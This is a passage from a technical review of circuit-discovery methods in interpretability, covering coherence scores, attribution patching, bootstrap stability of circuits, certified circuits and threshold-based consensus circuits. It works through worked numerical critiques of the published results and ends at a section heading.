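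Nonlinear steps cause a further error, even at a node with one input. Layer normalisation, which most transformers use in some form, rescales a vector to a standard size. Doubling the input leaves the output unchanged, so the output's derivative in the direction of the input is zero. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) gives the full Jacobian, and multiplying it by the input gives zero, apart from the effect of the small constant that software adds for numerical stability. The predicted activity on an edge that consists only of this step is therefore zero, whatever the real activity is. If the input and output vectors have equal lengths, C is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

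*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) shows that this problem occurs in practice in language models. In models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input did not reproduce the output. Golden then froze the scaling in the normalisation layers, the gates in the MLP layers and the attention patterns at their values for the current text. Multiplying the resulting Jacobian by the input reproduced the output with a relative error of about one in a million.

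An analyst could use such frozen Jacobians in EICS and add up the predictions from all of a node's inputs before comparing the total with the node's activity. The error would then be close to zero on every prompt. If the sum included only inputs from inside the circuit, the error would measure how much of the node's activity came from outside the circuit. That would help in judging whether the circuit is complete, but it would not measure coherence.

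Low inconsistency also doesn't guarantee robustness. Krasnovsky gives a limit on the effect of disturbances from outside the circuit, which is tighter when λ₂, the smallest positive eigenvalue of a matrix built from the edge Jacobians, is larger. Krasnovsky takes low inconsistency to imply a large λ₂. But a chain of ten nodes, each with an activity of 1 and a gain of 1 between neighbours, has zero inconsistency and a λ₂ of only 0.10. A chain of two such nodes has a λ₂ of 2, so the limit for the longer chain is about twenty times looser.

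### Checking emergence with single numbers

Suppose two parallel branches receive the same input, each with a gain of 1, and the circuit adds their outputs, so the whole circuit has a gain of 2. At α = 1, the circuit's effective information is ½ ln 5 ≈ 0.80, and each branch's is ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35. The circuit's value exceeds the sum of the branches' values by about 0.11, which gives a normalised emergence of about 0.14.

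If the two blocks are in a chain instead, the whole circuit has a gain of 1 and an effective information of 0.35. The parts still add up to 0.69, so emergence is zero. At α = 1, emergence is zero for any chain of two blocks with gains g and h, because (1 + g²)(1 + h²) is never smaller than 1 + g²h². A circuit whose components act one after another therefore scores zero even if it works well.

The result also depends on α and on whether the analyst uses the fast approximation. These are the normalised emergence values when each branch or block counts as one part:

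| Circuit | α = 1 | α = 0.1 | Fast approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parallel branches, gain 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two parallel branches, gain 1 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Two parallel branches, gain 1.5 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Chain of two blocks, gain 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chain of two blocks, gain 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Parallel branches that transmit more strongly have lower emergence. The fast approximation, which the paper recommends for ranking, cannot distinguish the three parallel circuits. Krasnovsky suggests either setting α to 1 or adjusting it to keep the whole circuit's effective information within a target range. The second option could change the emergence of the gain-2 chain from 0 to 0.30 with the same model and prompt.

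More noise can raise EICS. Krasnovsky argues that it must lower EICS, because it lowers the effective-information terms and raises inconsistency. But E is a ratio of those terms, so it can rise even when all of them fall. If the noise variance in the parallel circuit with gain 1 grows tenfold, α drops from 1 to 0.1 and E rises from 0.14 to 0.43. Before the increase, with an input of 1 and no noise in the recorded activities, C is 0.38 and EICS is 0.10. With gains of 1, C can't exceed √2, so the noisier circuit's EICS is at least 0.18.

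These figures treat each branch as one part and ignore the node that adds the branches. The printed formula subtracts a term for every node, including that one. Its Jacobian is (1, 1) and its term is ½ ln 3 = 0.55, which brings the total for the parts to 1.24. This exceeds the whole circuit's 0.80, so the emergence falls from 0.14 to zero.

### The six-node simulation

Krasnovsky tested EICS on an artificial circuit of six nodes, where each node's activity is a list of 32 numbers. Nodes 1 and 2 feed node 3, node 3 feeds nodes 4 and 5, and those two feed node 6. The connections are random matrices, and the two branches start out closely aligned. Krasnovsky added noise to the recorded activities at eleven levels, from 0 to 2, and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. As noise increased, inconsistency rose, and emergence and EICS fell.

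Emergence falls because the code gradually replaces the connection matrices on one branch with unrelated random ones as the noise level rises. The added noise itself does not cause the fall, because the code keeps α at 1 and calculates emergence from the connection matrices, which the noise does not affect. The paper describes the replacement openly, but this step builds the decline into the simulation.

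Inconsistency responded to the noise but did not start at zero. C should be about 0.40 with no noise and about 0.85 at the highest noise level, based on the scales of the random matrices. The starting value comes from nodes 3 and 6, which each add two inputs.

The code also differs from the printed formula by subtracting one term for each of two branches instead of one for each node. It describes the whole circuit as the sum of two paths, one from node 1 through node 4 and the other from node 2 through node 5. But the circuit has four paths, because node 3 passes both inputs to both branches.

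With node terms included, emergence in this simulation would be zero at every noise level, and so would EICS as printed. Without noise, the matrix scales limit the whole circuit's effective information to about 13 on average, or about 20 with all four paths included, while the node terms add up to at least 30. The program adds noise by making the branches less aligned, which lowers the whole circuit's value further.

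Krasnovsky also proposed a test on a language model but did not run it. The analyst would use attribution graphs to find a fact-retrieval circuit, then calculate EICS for questions with verifiable answers and for prompts designed to make the model hallucinate (state something false as if it were true). Krasnovsky predicted higher scores for the questions with verifiable answers. The test would also compare EICS with simpler warning signs, including the entropy of the model's output and the variance of an ensemble, and would evaluate each part of EICS separately. The abstract of the journal version, published in December 2025, still mentions only the toy check.

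### Circuit-based signals of wrong answers

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) built a pruned attribution graph for each step a Llama model with 8 billion weights took to solve a problem. They then trained a classifier to recognise wrong steps from properties of the graph, such as the number of active features, their strengths and the density of connections.

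They report AUROC, the chance that a random wrong step gets a higher error score than a random correct one. Guessing gives 50 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task | Graph classifier | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 92.47 | 76.45 |
| Boolean logic | 75.87 | 58.81 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics in words) | 70.17 | 62.55 |

The classifier also received the probability and entropy of the model's output, so part of its signal was ordinary predictive uncertainty. That part was probably small, because neither measure alone scored above 62 on arithmetic. Removing the features that described the graph's shape reduced the arithmetic score from 92.47 to 90.89, and removing those that described the activity and influence of individual nodes reduced it to 88.31. Because the groups overlap, these small drops do not show how much each group could predict alone.

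A classifier with a good AUROC can still produce many false alarms when errors are rare. Only 0.2 per cent of the Boolean steps were wrong. To catch 95 per cent of them, the classifier had to flag 79 per cent of the correct steps. In 100,000 steps, it would catch 190 of the 200 errors and raise about 79,000 false alarms.

The signal also transferred poorly between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.04 on GSM8K, and one trained on GSM8K scored 45.77 on Boolean logic, which is worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the performance. An EICS threshold chosen for one task might likewise fail on another. Zhao and colleagues' method takes too much compute, so they do not offer it as a practical checker.

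The researchers used the classifier to find the cause of one error. When the model evaluated 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), it multiplied 7 by 14 too early. The classifier flagged that step, and the researchers traced the warning to a strongly active feature associated with multiplication. When they set the feature to zero, the model added 14 and 7 and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These cases are evidence that individual features can cause errors, but not that the overall shape of a graph does.

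In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined the shape of the graph. In retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers a question using documents that a search system has found. The researchers took 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each of three question sets, using another language model to judge correctness. Graphs for correct answers had longer paths, more connections and less influence concentrated in one node. A longer answer adds nodes to the graph, which can lengthen the paths, so comparing answers of equal length would give stronger evidence that these differences reflect the quality of the reasoning.

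Guo and colleagues trained a detector on half of the graphs and tested it on the rest. On average, the detector was 11.53 per cent more accurate than the model was when asked whether its own answer was correct. The comparison favours the detector because it learned from 500 labelled graphs per question set, while the model had no such training.

They also adjusted the model's attention. In the early layers, they strengthened the links among the words of the question and weakened attention to the retrieved documents. In later layers, they strengthened the question's influence on the answer. On 667 questions with both relevant and irrelevant documents, accuracy rose from 56.5 to 61.6 per cent, or about 34 more correct answers. This supports their explanation that the errors occur because the question has too little influence on the model, but it does not test the graph detector.

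*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found average differences in graph structure between 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers from a small model that reads images and text. In *Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment*, Tulchinskii, Kushnareva and colleagues use a smaller part of the model, identifying attention heads whose internal matching scores help separate valid from invalid logical inferences. Like the graph classifiers, these studies support the idea that internal activity contains information about errors, but none of them tests EICS.

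### The circuit as a given

Krasnovsky acknowledges that EICS is only as meaningful as the circuit the analyst supplies. The formula does not compare the circuit with the model's answer, so a circuit that has no effect on the answer could score higher than the one that produces it. The score also depends on how the analyst draws the circuit. In the example of a node that adds two inputs of 1, treating the inputs as one node with two numbers reduces C from 0.45 to 0, even though the model and its activity do not change.

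EICS therefore describes how a chosen circuit behaves on one input, not how sure an analyst should be that it is the right circuit. The choice of circuit depends on pruning thresholds and the prompts used to find it. Two analysts could find different circuits for the same behaviour and get a high score for each. To measure the uncertainty in the choice of circuit, they would have to repeat the search under different conditions and compare the results.

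## Circuits found again from resampled data

To measure how much a circuit depends on the prompts used to find it, an analyst can change the prompts, search again and compare the results. Méloux and colleagues did this with three language models. They treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample that should come with a measure of its variability. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated searches to build the circuit, keeping only the parts that nearly every search finds. It offers a mathematical guarantee that a limited number of changes to the dataset will not alter those choices.

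### From one prompt to a population

For one pair of prompts, the causal effect of an edge is the change in the model's output metric when the edge's activity on the clean prompt gives way to its activity on the corrupted prompt:

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x))

Here x is the clean prompt, x′ the corrupted prompt, Mₑ the activity of edge e, and Y the metric, such as a logit difference. This reverses the Eiffel Tower example in the first section, which restored clean activity to a corrupted run.

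As the first section described, the analyst averages S over many pairs and keeps the edges with the largest averages. With N pairs, the average for edge e estimates the population mean μₑ with a standard error of σₑ/√N, where σₑ is the standard deviation of the effect across pairs.

Exact calculation takes two runs of the model for every combination of edge and pair. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that many circuit studies use, has 32,491 edges, so 100 pairs would take about 6.5 million runs.

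### Edge attribution patching

Edge attribution patching (EAP) is the gradient approximation mentioned in the first section. It needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates the gradients, to estimate the effects of all the edges:

S ≈ (Mₑ(x′) − Mₑ(x)) · ∂Y/∂Mₑ

with the gradient taken at the clean prompt. This is accurate if the metric changes in a straight line between the two activities. Suppose instead that the metric equals an edge's activity when the activity is positive, and is 0 otherwise. If the activity is 1 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, the true effect is a fall of 1. The gradient at the clean prompt is 1, so EAP estimates a fall of 4. If the two prompts trade places, the true effect is a rise of 1, but the gradient is 0 and EAP misses it.

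EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted runs. One version moves the edge's activity gradually from one value to the other. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first quarter of the way from 1 to −3 and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.25 and EAP-IG correctly estimates a fall of 1. A variant that takes less compute, clean-corrupted, averages only the gradients at the two ends and estimates a fall of 2.

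The other version of EAP-IG changes the input in steps, and the edge's activity changes as a result. It multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activity, even if most of that change happens at one stage of the path. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) shows that this can rank edges in the wrong order. For example, suppose the input moves from 0 to 1, an edge's activity is the square of the input, and the metric rises with the activity only until the activity reaches 0.25. The true effect is 0.25. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 after that, so EAP-IG gives 0.5 and ranks this edge above one with a true effect of 0.4. The paper's method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activity at that step, which gives 0.25.

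Such errors are common. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared plain EAP with exact patching and found a weak correlation (R² = 0.27). In *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), one attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact effect but 27th by the gradient approximation. The reference circuit had 20 heads, so selecting the top 20 by the approximation would have left that head out.

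### Small differences at the cut-off

Even with exact scores, the circuit can change from sample to sample, because a small difference in score can decide whether an edge is included or left out. Suppose two independent edges have true mean effects of 1.0 and 0.9, with standard deviations equal to their means, and the circuit has room for only one. With 100 inputs, the standard errors of the two averages are 0.1 and 0.09. The difference between the averages has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.09²) = 0.135, so the weaker edge scores higher in about 23 per cent of samples. Two analysts with separate samples would choose different edges about 35 per cent of the time.

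With 1,000 inputs, the weaker edge would rank above the stronger one in about 1 per cent of samples. With 100 inputs and standard deviations half as large, it would do so in about 7 per cent. The order also reverses less often when the two edges' effects rise and fall together from prompt to prompt. A correlation of 0.5 between the two effects would lower the figure from 23 to about 15 per cent.

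Méloux and colleagues measured this variation in GPT-2 small with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. It was about 0.5 for exact effects and often above 1 for EAP. EAP's scores generally had smaller standard deviations than the exact effects, but their means were smaller by an even larger factor.

They describe the extra variation as noise from the approximation. But the coefficient of variation alone cannot separate noise from real differences between prompts. If half the prompts use only edge A and the other half use only edge B, each with an effect of 1, then each edge has a mean effect of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The coefficient of variation is 1 for both edges, even though every score is exact.

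### A hundred resamples

Méloux and colleagues studied three tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads a prompt such as "Jessica and Rachel went to the garden. Rachel gave a drink to" and should continue with "Jessica". In subject-verb agreement (SVA), it should choose a singular or plural verb to match a noun. In Greater-Than, it should name a year later than the one in the prompt. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B (a newer model from Meta) and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which is Llama-3.2-1B trained to follow instructions.

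For each task and model they made 100 bootstrap datasets by drawing prompt pairs from the original dataset with replacement. A bootstrap dataset has the original size but on average contains only about 63 per cent of the original examples, some of them more than once. They ran EAP-IG on each dataset and compared every pair of the resulting circuits. They also repeated the search on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. These are the mean Jaccard indices, with the share of prompts on which the bootstrap circuits and the full model gave different outputs:

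| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases | Circuit error (bootstrap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| IOI, Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| SVA, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 |
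| SVA, Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 |
| SVA, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 | 0.440 |

Two circuits of equal size share about 72 per cent of their edges if their Jaccard index is 0.561, and about 88 per cent if it is 0.790. The researchers did not paraphrase the SVA prompts, which they considered too simple, so the average for paraphrases covers fewer cases. On the five combinations included in all three tests, the averages are 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases.

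Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. But new datasets also have sampling noise. If they had the same size as the original and came from the same population, their circuits should vary about as much as the bootstrap circuits do. The large gap suggests that the datasets differed in some other way, such as size or prompt variety. The difference in circuit error also suggests this. For Llama on IOI, the error was 0.66 with bootstrap datasets and 0.15 with new ones.

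Stability under paraphrase also depends on how the analyst mixes the prompts. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written from several templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for different words. For SVA in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped a lot within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Circuits for IOI and Greater-Than also differed between templates. If every dataset contains the same mixture of templates, the average scores and the resulting circuit can be stable even though no single prompt uses that whole circuit.

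Wu and colleagues kept the templates separate and drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's. The two methods were about equally faithful, so CEAP did not gain stability by choosing irrelevant edges. Some of the variation therefore comes from the scoring method, and a better approximation can reduce it.

Low overlap does not show that the model performs the task in different ways, either. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using sets of words that were common or rare in the training data. The circuits had different edges, but edges found with one set of words also worked on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most word sets recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance. Repeated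 searches with the same kind of words also found different circuits that worked equally well. As a check, the researchers trained small models to use two different rules, and their tests detected the difference.

### Seven searches with different settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the settings of the search. They varied the scoring method, how the search combined scores across prompts (sum or median), and what replaced the activity of edges outside the circuit. The replacement was either activity from the corrupted prompt ("patching") or an average activity ("mean"). They compared each of seven circuits with a median circuit calculated from all seven. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on two tasks, where overlap is the Jaccard index with the median circuit:

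| Settings | Greater-Than: edges | Overlap | Error | IOI: edges | Overlap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, sum, patching | 23 | 0.417 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.286 | 0.69 |
| EAP-IG (activations), sum, patching | 17 | 0.098 | 0.20 | 12 | 0.125 | 0.69 |
| EAP-IG (inputs), median, patching | 10 | 0.086 | 0.20 | 6 | 1.000 | 0.69 |
| EAP-IG (inputs), sum, mean | 28 | 1.000 | 0.19 | 7 | 0.182 | 0.72 |
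| EAP-IG (inputs), sum, mean by position | 33 | 0.298 | 0.41 | 6 | 1.000 | 0.82 |
| EAP-IG (inputs), sum, patching | 16 | 0.571 | 0.20 | 7 | 0.182 | 0.69 |
| Clean-corrupted, sum, patching | 16 | 0.419 | 0.20 | 9 | 0.071 | 0.69 |

The lowest overlap, 0.071, is between a circuit of nine edges and one of six, which share one of their 14 distinct edges. This overlap is small but far greater than chance would give. Two random selections of those sizes from the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small would share an edge about once in 600 tries.

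Circuit size explains some of the other low values. The 16-edge Greater-Than circuit with an overlap of 0.571 is entirely contained in the 28-edge median circuit. One circuit for the ordinary Llama model on IOI has an overlap of 0.016 because it has 448 edges, including all seven edges of the median circuit.

The circuits in the table each gave a different output from the full model on at least 69 per cent of IOI prompts and on 73 to 76 per cent of SVA prompts. Low overlap between circuits that fail to reproduce a behaviour is evidence that the search is unreliable, but it cannot show that the behaviour has several good explanations (non-identifiability). Méloux and colleagues say that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it.

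The errors also hardly depend on which edges the circuit contains. All five IOI circuits that used patching have an error of 0.69, although they have between 3 and 12 edges and several have little in common. The error changes only when the replacement method changes. The five patching circuits for Greater-Than also share one error, 0.20. These circuits may be so small that they have almost no effect, and the output would then come mainly from the replacement activity in the rest of the model. If so, a circuit with no edges would have nearly the same error, which would be easy to check. Even the fairly low error on Greater-Than is therefore weak evidence that those circuits work.

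GPT-2 small did better on IOI, with errors between 0.10 and 0.14, but there too one circuit's overlap with the median was only 0.042. Méloux and colleagues found 330 circuits when they varied several settings at once for this model on Greater-Than. Together these circuits used only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges, so the searches produced different circuits from a small set of edges.

### Changing the strength of the corruption

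Another experiment corrupted the prompts by adding random noise to GPT-2 small's internal representation of each token. The amplitude ranged from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the amplitude, and the coefficient of variation of their Jaccard index was highest at about 0.2.

The circuits found with very weak and with strong noise may both be correct, because weak noise identifies edges that carry small disturbances, while strong noise identifies edges that matter when the model loses most of the information in the prompt. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting results over a range of noise amplitudes, so that readers can see whether a circuit appears only at one.

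### The 0.8 guideline

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers make at least 100 bootstrap datasets and report the mean Jaccard index between the resulting circuits. They tentatively propose a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. In the bootstrap results above, only GPT-2 small on SVA reaches 0.8, and its circuit has just one edge.

For circuits of ten edges, the guideline allows about one substitution. The index is 9/11, or 0.82, if two circuits share nine of their ten edges, and 8/12, or 0.67, if they share eight. Very large circuits can pass by chance, because two random selections of 90 per cent of a model's edges have an index of about 0.82. The guideline also doesn't require the circuit to be faithful. For Llama on SVA, circuits from new datasets had an index of 0.80 and an error of 0.77.

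To interpret the overlap between two circuits, it can help to compare it with chance and to measure containment, the share of the smaller circuit's edges that are also in the larger one. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports both for circuits from different random seeds. On IOI, the median Jaccard index was 0.53, well below 0.8 but 205 times the value expected by chance. The median containment was 0.93, so the circuits were nearly nested and most of their disagreement came from a difference in size.

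Researchers can also use the bootstrap to choose a circuit's edges. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) calculates each edge's average score on many bootstrap datasets and keeps the edge if a 95 per cent confidence interval does not contain a threshold. The interval is the mean ± 1.96 · σ/√τ, where σ is the standard deviation of the bootstrap averages and τ is the number of bootstrap datasets. But σ already estimates the standard error of the average, so dividing by √τ makes the interval too narrow. If an edge has a mean of 0.1 and σ is also 0.1, the interval should run from about −0.10 to 0.30. With 100 bootstrap datasets, the formula gives 0.08 to 0.12, and adding more bootstrap datasets would narrow it further even with no new prompts.

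### Votes from random subsets

Anani and colleagues also choose components by repeating the search. They start with a concept dataset, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles, and any algorithm that turns a dataset into a circuit of neurons or edges. They delete each example with probability p, run the algorithm on the examples that remain, and repeat this 1,000 times with fresh deletions. Each run counts as a vote for or against every component. (Parekh also counts how often an edge survives, but over different pruning thresholds.)

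The procedure certifies a component as part of the circuit if its probability of inclusion is above a threshold τ, and as outside the circuit if its probability of exclusion is above τ. Otherwise the procedure abstains, and the component is left out of the circuit without a certificate. With τ = 0.95, a neuron included in 70 per cent of the runs would belong to a circuit chosen by majority vote but not to a certified one.

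Since 1,000 runs only estimate these probabilities, each component must pass a statistical test. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) developed this kind of test to certify the label of each pixel in an image. The test corrects for testing many components at once, so the chance of even one wrong certificate stays below a chosen limit. For 3,840 neurons, a limit of 0.001 and τ = 0.95, a neuron needs about 980 of the 1,000 votes.

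### How many edits the certificate covers

An edit adds, removes or replaces one example. The theorem in *Certified Circuits* guarantees that certified decisions stay the same for every dataset within r edits of the original, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. In the image experiments τ is 0.95 and p is 0.6. The formula gives log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, so r is 1. The analyst could replace any one photograph, and the guarantee would still hold.

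The formula follows from the chance that random deletion removes every edited example. If an analyst replaces one photograph, a run deletes that photograph with probability 0.6, leaving the same dataset as before and therefore the same vote. A component's probability of inclusion can therefore fall by at most 0.4, from above 0.95 to above 0.55, which is still a majority. With two replacements, a run deletes both only 36 per cent of the time, so the probability could fall by 0.64, to 0.31, and the guarantee covers only one edit. In general, a majority is safe if τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least 0.5, and solving for r gives the formula. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) first proved the bound for classifiers of sequences such as computer files, and showed that random deletions alone also protect against insertions and substitutions.

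This reasoning proves only that the majority vote cannot change, whereas the published theorem states that the decision of the full procedure, including its option to abstain, cannot change. Suppose every run on the original photographs includes a certain neuron. An analyst then replaces one photograph with an odd one that makes the algorithm drop the neuron in every run that includes that photograph. The odd photograph is kept in 40 per cent of runs, so the neuron's probability of inclusion falls from 1 to 0.6. A majority of runs still include the neuron, but 0.6 is below the 0.95 threshold, so the procedure abstains and the neuron leaves the circuit.

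A component stays certified after r edits only if its probability remains above τ. Even for a component that every run includes, the bound can guarantee this only if pʳ > τ. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, it cannot guarantee certification after even one edit. With p = 0.99, it could guarantee certification for at most 5 edits, while the published formula gives 59.

### Radii of 59 and empty datasets

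Raising p increases the radius but leaves the algorithm with less data. In the image experiments, an average of 20 of the 50 photographs remain in each run. The language experiments use 100 prompts and deletion probabilities up to 0.99. At 0.99, one prompt remains on average, and about 37 per cent of runs would have none.

If an empty dataset gave an empty circuit, no edge could be in more than 63 per cent of the circuits, so none could pass a threshold of 0.85 or higher. Anani and colleagues do report certified edges at this setting, so their software must handle empty datasets differently. If it draws again whenever a dataset is empty, the theorem no longer applies exactly. The same argument about deleted examples then gives a radius of 33 for replacements instead of 59, because many of the runs that were certain to agree were those with empty datasets.

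Larger datasets avoid this problem. With 50 photographs per class, certified image circuits became much less accurate at radii of 11 and 59. With 1,000 photographs per class, they were more accurate than ordinary circuits even at a radius of 59.

### Results on images and text

Anani and colleagues searched the image classifier ResNet-101 for circuits for 100 ImageNet classes. They set the activity of every neuron outside a circuit to zero and measured how often the network still named the right class. The comparison method ran the same search once, without voting. They let each method use the circuit size that gave it the best accuracy.

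| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| OOD-CV (unusual settings and poses) | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool classifiers) | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.94 |

The certified circuit for ImageNet kept 34 per cent of the neurons, while the ordinary one kept 70 per cent. A majority vote over the same 1,000 runs did better than a single search but worse than certification, so the strict threshold improved results beyond what averaging achieved. In the circuit for digital watches, neurons on which the procedure abstained often responded to hands and wrists.

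These accuracies do not measure faithfulness. Each class's circuit is tested only on images of that class, so a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100 per cent for crocodiles. A faithful circuit would reproduce the network's mistakes, but on ImageNet-A the certified circuits are right 94 per cent of the time and the full network 7 per cent. Removing neurons that support other classes raises the score whether or not the remaining neurons explain how the network recognises a crocodile. Testing each circuit on images of other classes would reveal this. The ImageNet row also uses the same photographs to find and test the circuits. On a Vision Transformer, the best accuracies of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points.

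For text, Anani and colleagues applied the procedure to EAP-IG on GPT-2 small. Certified and ordinary circuits both reached perfect accuracy on new prompts for IOI, Greater-Than and a harder version of IOI. The certified circuits were smaller. On IOI they contained 12.9 per cent of all edges, compared with 30 per cent for the ordinary circuits, and on Greater-Than they contained 1 per cent, compared with 4 per cent. The researchers chose the best of nine combinations of τ and p for each task, which gave certification more chances to do well.

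Even 1 per cent of GPT-2 small's edges is about 325 edges, many more than the 5 to 21 in the IOI circuits that Méloux and colleagues compared across settings. Circuit size may explain the difference in accuracy between the two papers better than certification does, since ordinary EAP-IG circuits also reached perfect accuracy once they were large enough.

### Certified circuits and the bootstrap

Anani and colleagues repeated their procedure 40 times with different random deletions, and the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.973. The photographs were the same in every run, though the paper presents this result as an answer to the instability that Méloux and colleagues found. Averaging over more deletions will make repeated votes agree on any fixed dataset, even an unusual one. Anani and colleagues came closer to testing new data when they searched for circuits again on other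 sets of images, such as OOD-CV. Certified circuits from the original and new images generally overlapped more than ordinary ones did, although results varied widely on ImageNet-O, which contains objects from outside the ImageNet classes.

The certificate for images covers one edit to the dataset, so it does not cover a bootstrap sample of 50 photographs, which leaves out about 18 of them and repeats others, putting it about 18 edits from the original. A bootstrap sample of 100 prompts is about 37 edits from the original, which is within the published radius of 59 but outside the radius of 33 that redrawing empty datasets would give.

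The certificate holds only within its radius, for one model and one discovery algorithm with fixed settings. A different metric or corruption method could produce another certified circuit that shares few edges with the first. A circuit would also be certified if the algorithm returned it regardless of the data, just as a constant attribution gets a perfect stability score.

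## Circuits pruned again under different thresholds

CIRCUS, which Parekh proposed in March 2026, calculates one attribution graph for one prompt and prunes it repeatedly with different thresholds for nodes and edges. Unlike the resampling studies, which change the prompts and search for the circuit again, it keeps the prompt and the model fixed. The two thresholds are the only analyst's settings (s in the notation of the first section) that change.

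Any difference between circuits pruned from the same graph at different thresholds comes from the analysis. By contrast, a circuit that changes after retraining may reflect a new mechanism in the model, and one that changes with the prompts may reflect a small sample or a model that handles the new prompts differently. More data would not remove the difference caused by pruning, because thresholds of 80 and 90 per cent would still keep different numbers of nodes.

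Analysts use different thresholds. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe *circuit-tracer*, a software library that builds the same kind of graph and lets users choose both thresholds. Their worked example uses 80 per cent for nodes and 95 per cent for edges, while Ameisen and colleagues use 80 and 98. Neither pair is a mistake, but the choice strongly affects what the reader sees, because Ameisen and colleagues' default pruning removes about 90 per cent of the nodes and 99.8 per cent of the edges.

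In a blog post, *The Parliament in the Model*, Parekh argues that published circuits may depend as much on analysts' choices as on the model. The post lists the scoring method, the set of examples and the threshold among these choices, but CIRCUS varies only the threshold. Varying the threshold adds very little computation. Building the graph takes a backward pass through the model for each node whose inputs the analyst wants, while pruning it again takes only arithmetic on stored weights.

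### Inclusion frequency and the consensus circuit

If an analyst prunes the graph under B settings, the inclusion frequency of an edge e is

s(e) = (number of settings that keep e) / B

The consensus circuit consists of the edges that survive under every setting, so s(e) = 1 for each of them. CIRCUS calls these edges the core. Contingent edges survive under only some settings, and noise edges survive under none. Influence retained is the share of the full graph's influence on the output that a circuit's edges carry.

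A graph with five edges and three settings could give these results:

| Edge | Share of influence | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | s(e) | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.40 | kept | kept | kept | 1 | core |
| b | 0.25 | kept | kept | kept | 1 | core |
| c | 0.15 | kept | – | kept | 2/3 | contingent |
| d | 0.12 | – | kept | kept | 2/3 | contingent |
| e | 0.08 | – | – | – | 0 | noise |

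The consensus circuit is {a, b}. Its influence retained, the sum of its edges' shares, is 0.65, compared with 0.92 for the union, which contains every edge that at least one setting keeps. None of the three settings produces {a, b} by itself.

Parekh compares inclusion frequencies to inclusion probabilities in Bayesian variable selection, where a variable's inclusion probability is the total probability of the models that contain it. The data help determine each model's weight in the Bayesian case, whereas CIRCUS gives equal weight to every setting the analyst lists. Adding a fourth setting that keeps only a and c would raise the frequency of c from 2/3 to 3/4 and remove b from the core, without any new evidence about the network. For the same reason, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varies many other circuit settings, describes its combinations as a designed grid rather than an independent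 sample and calculates no p-value across them.

### Stability selection and its error guarantee

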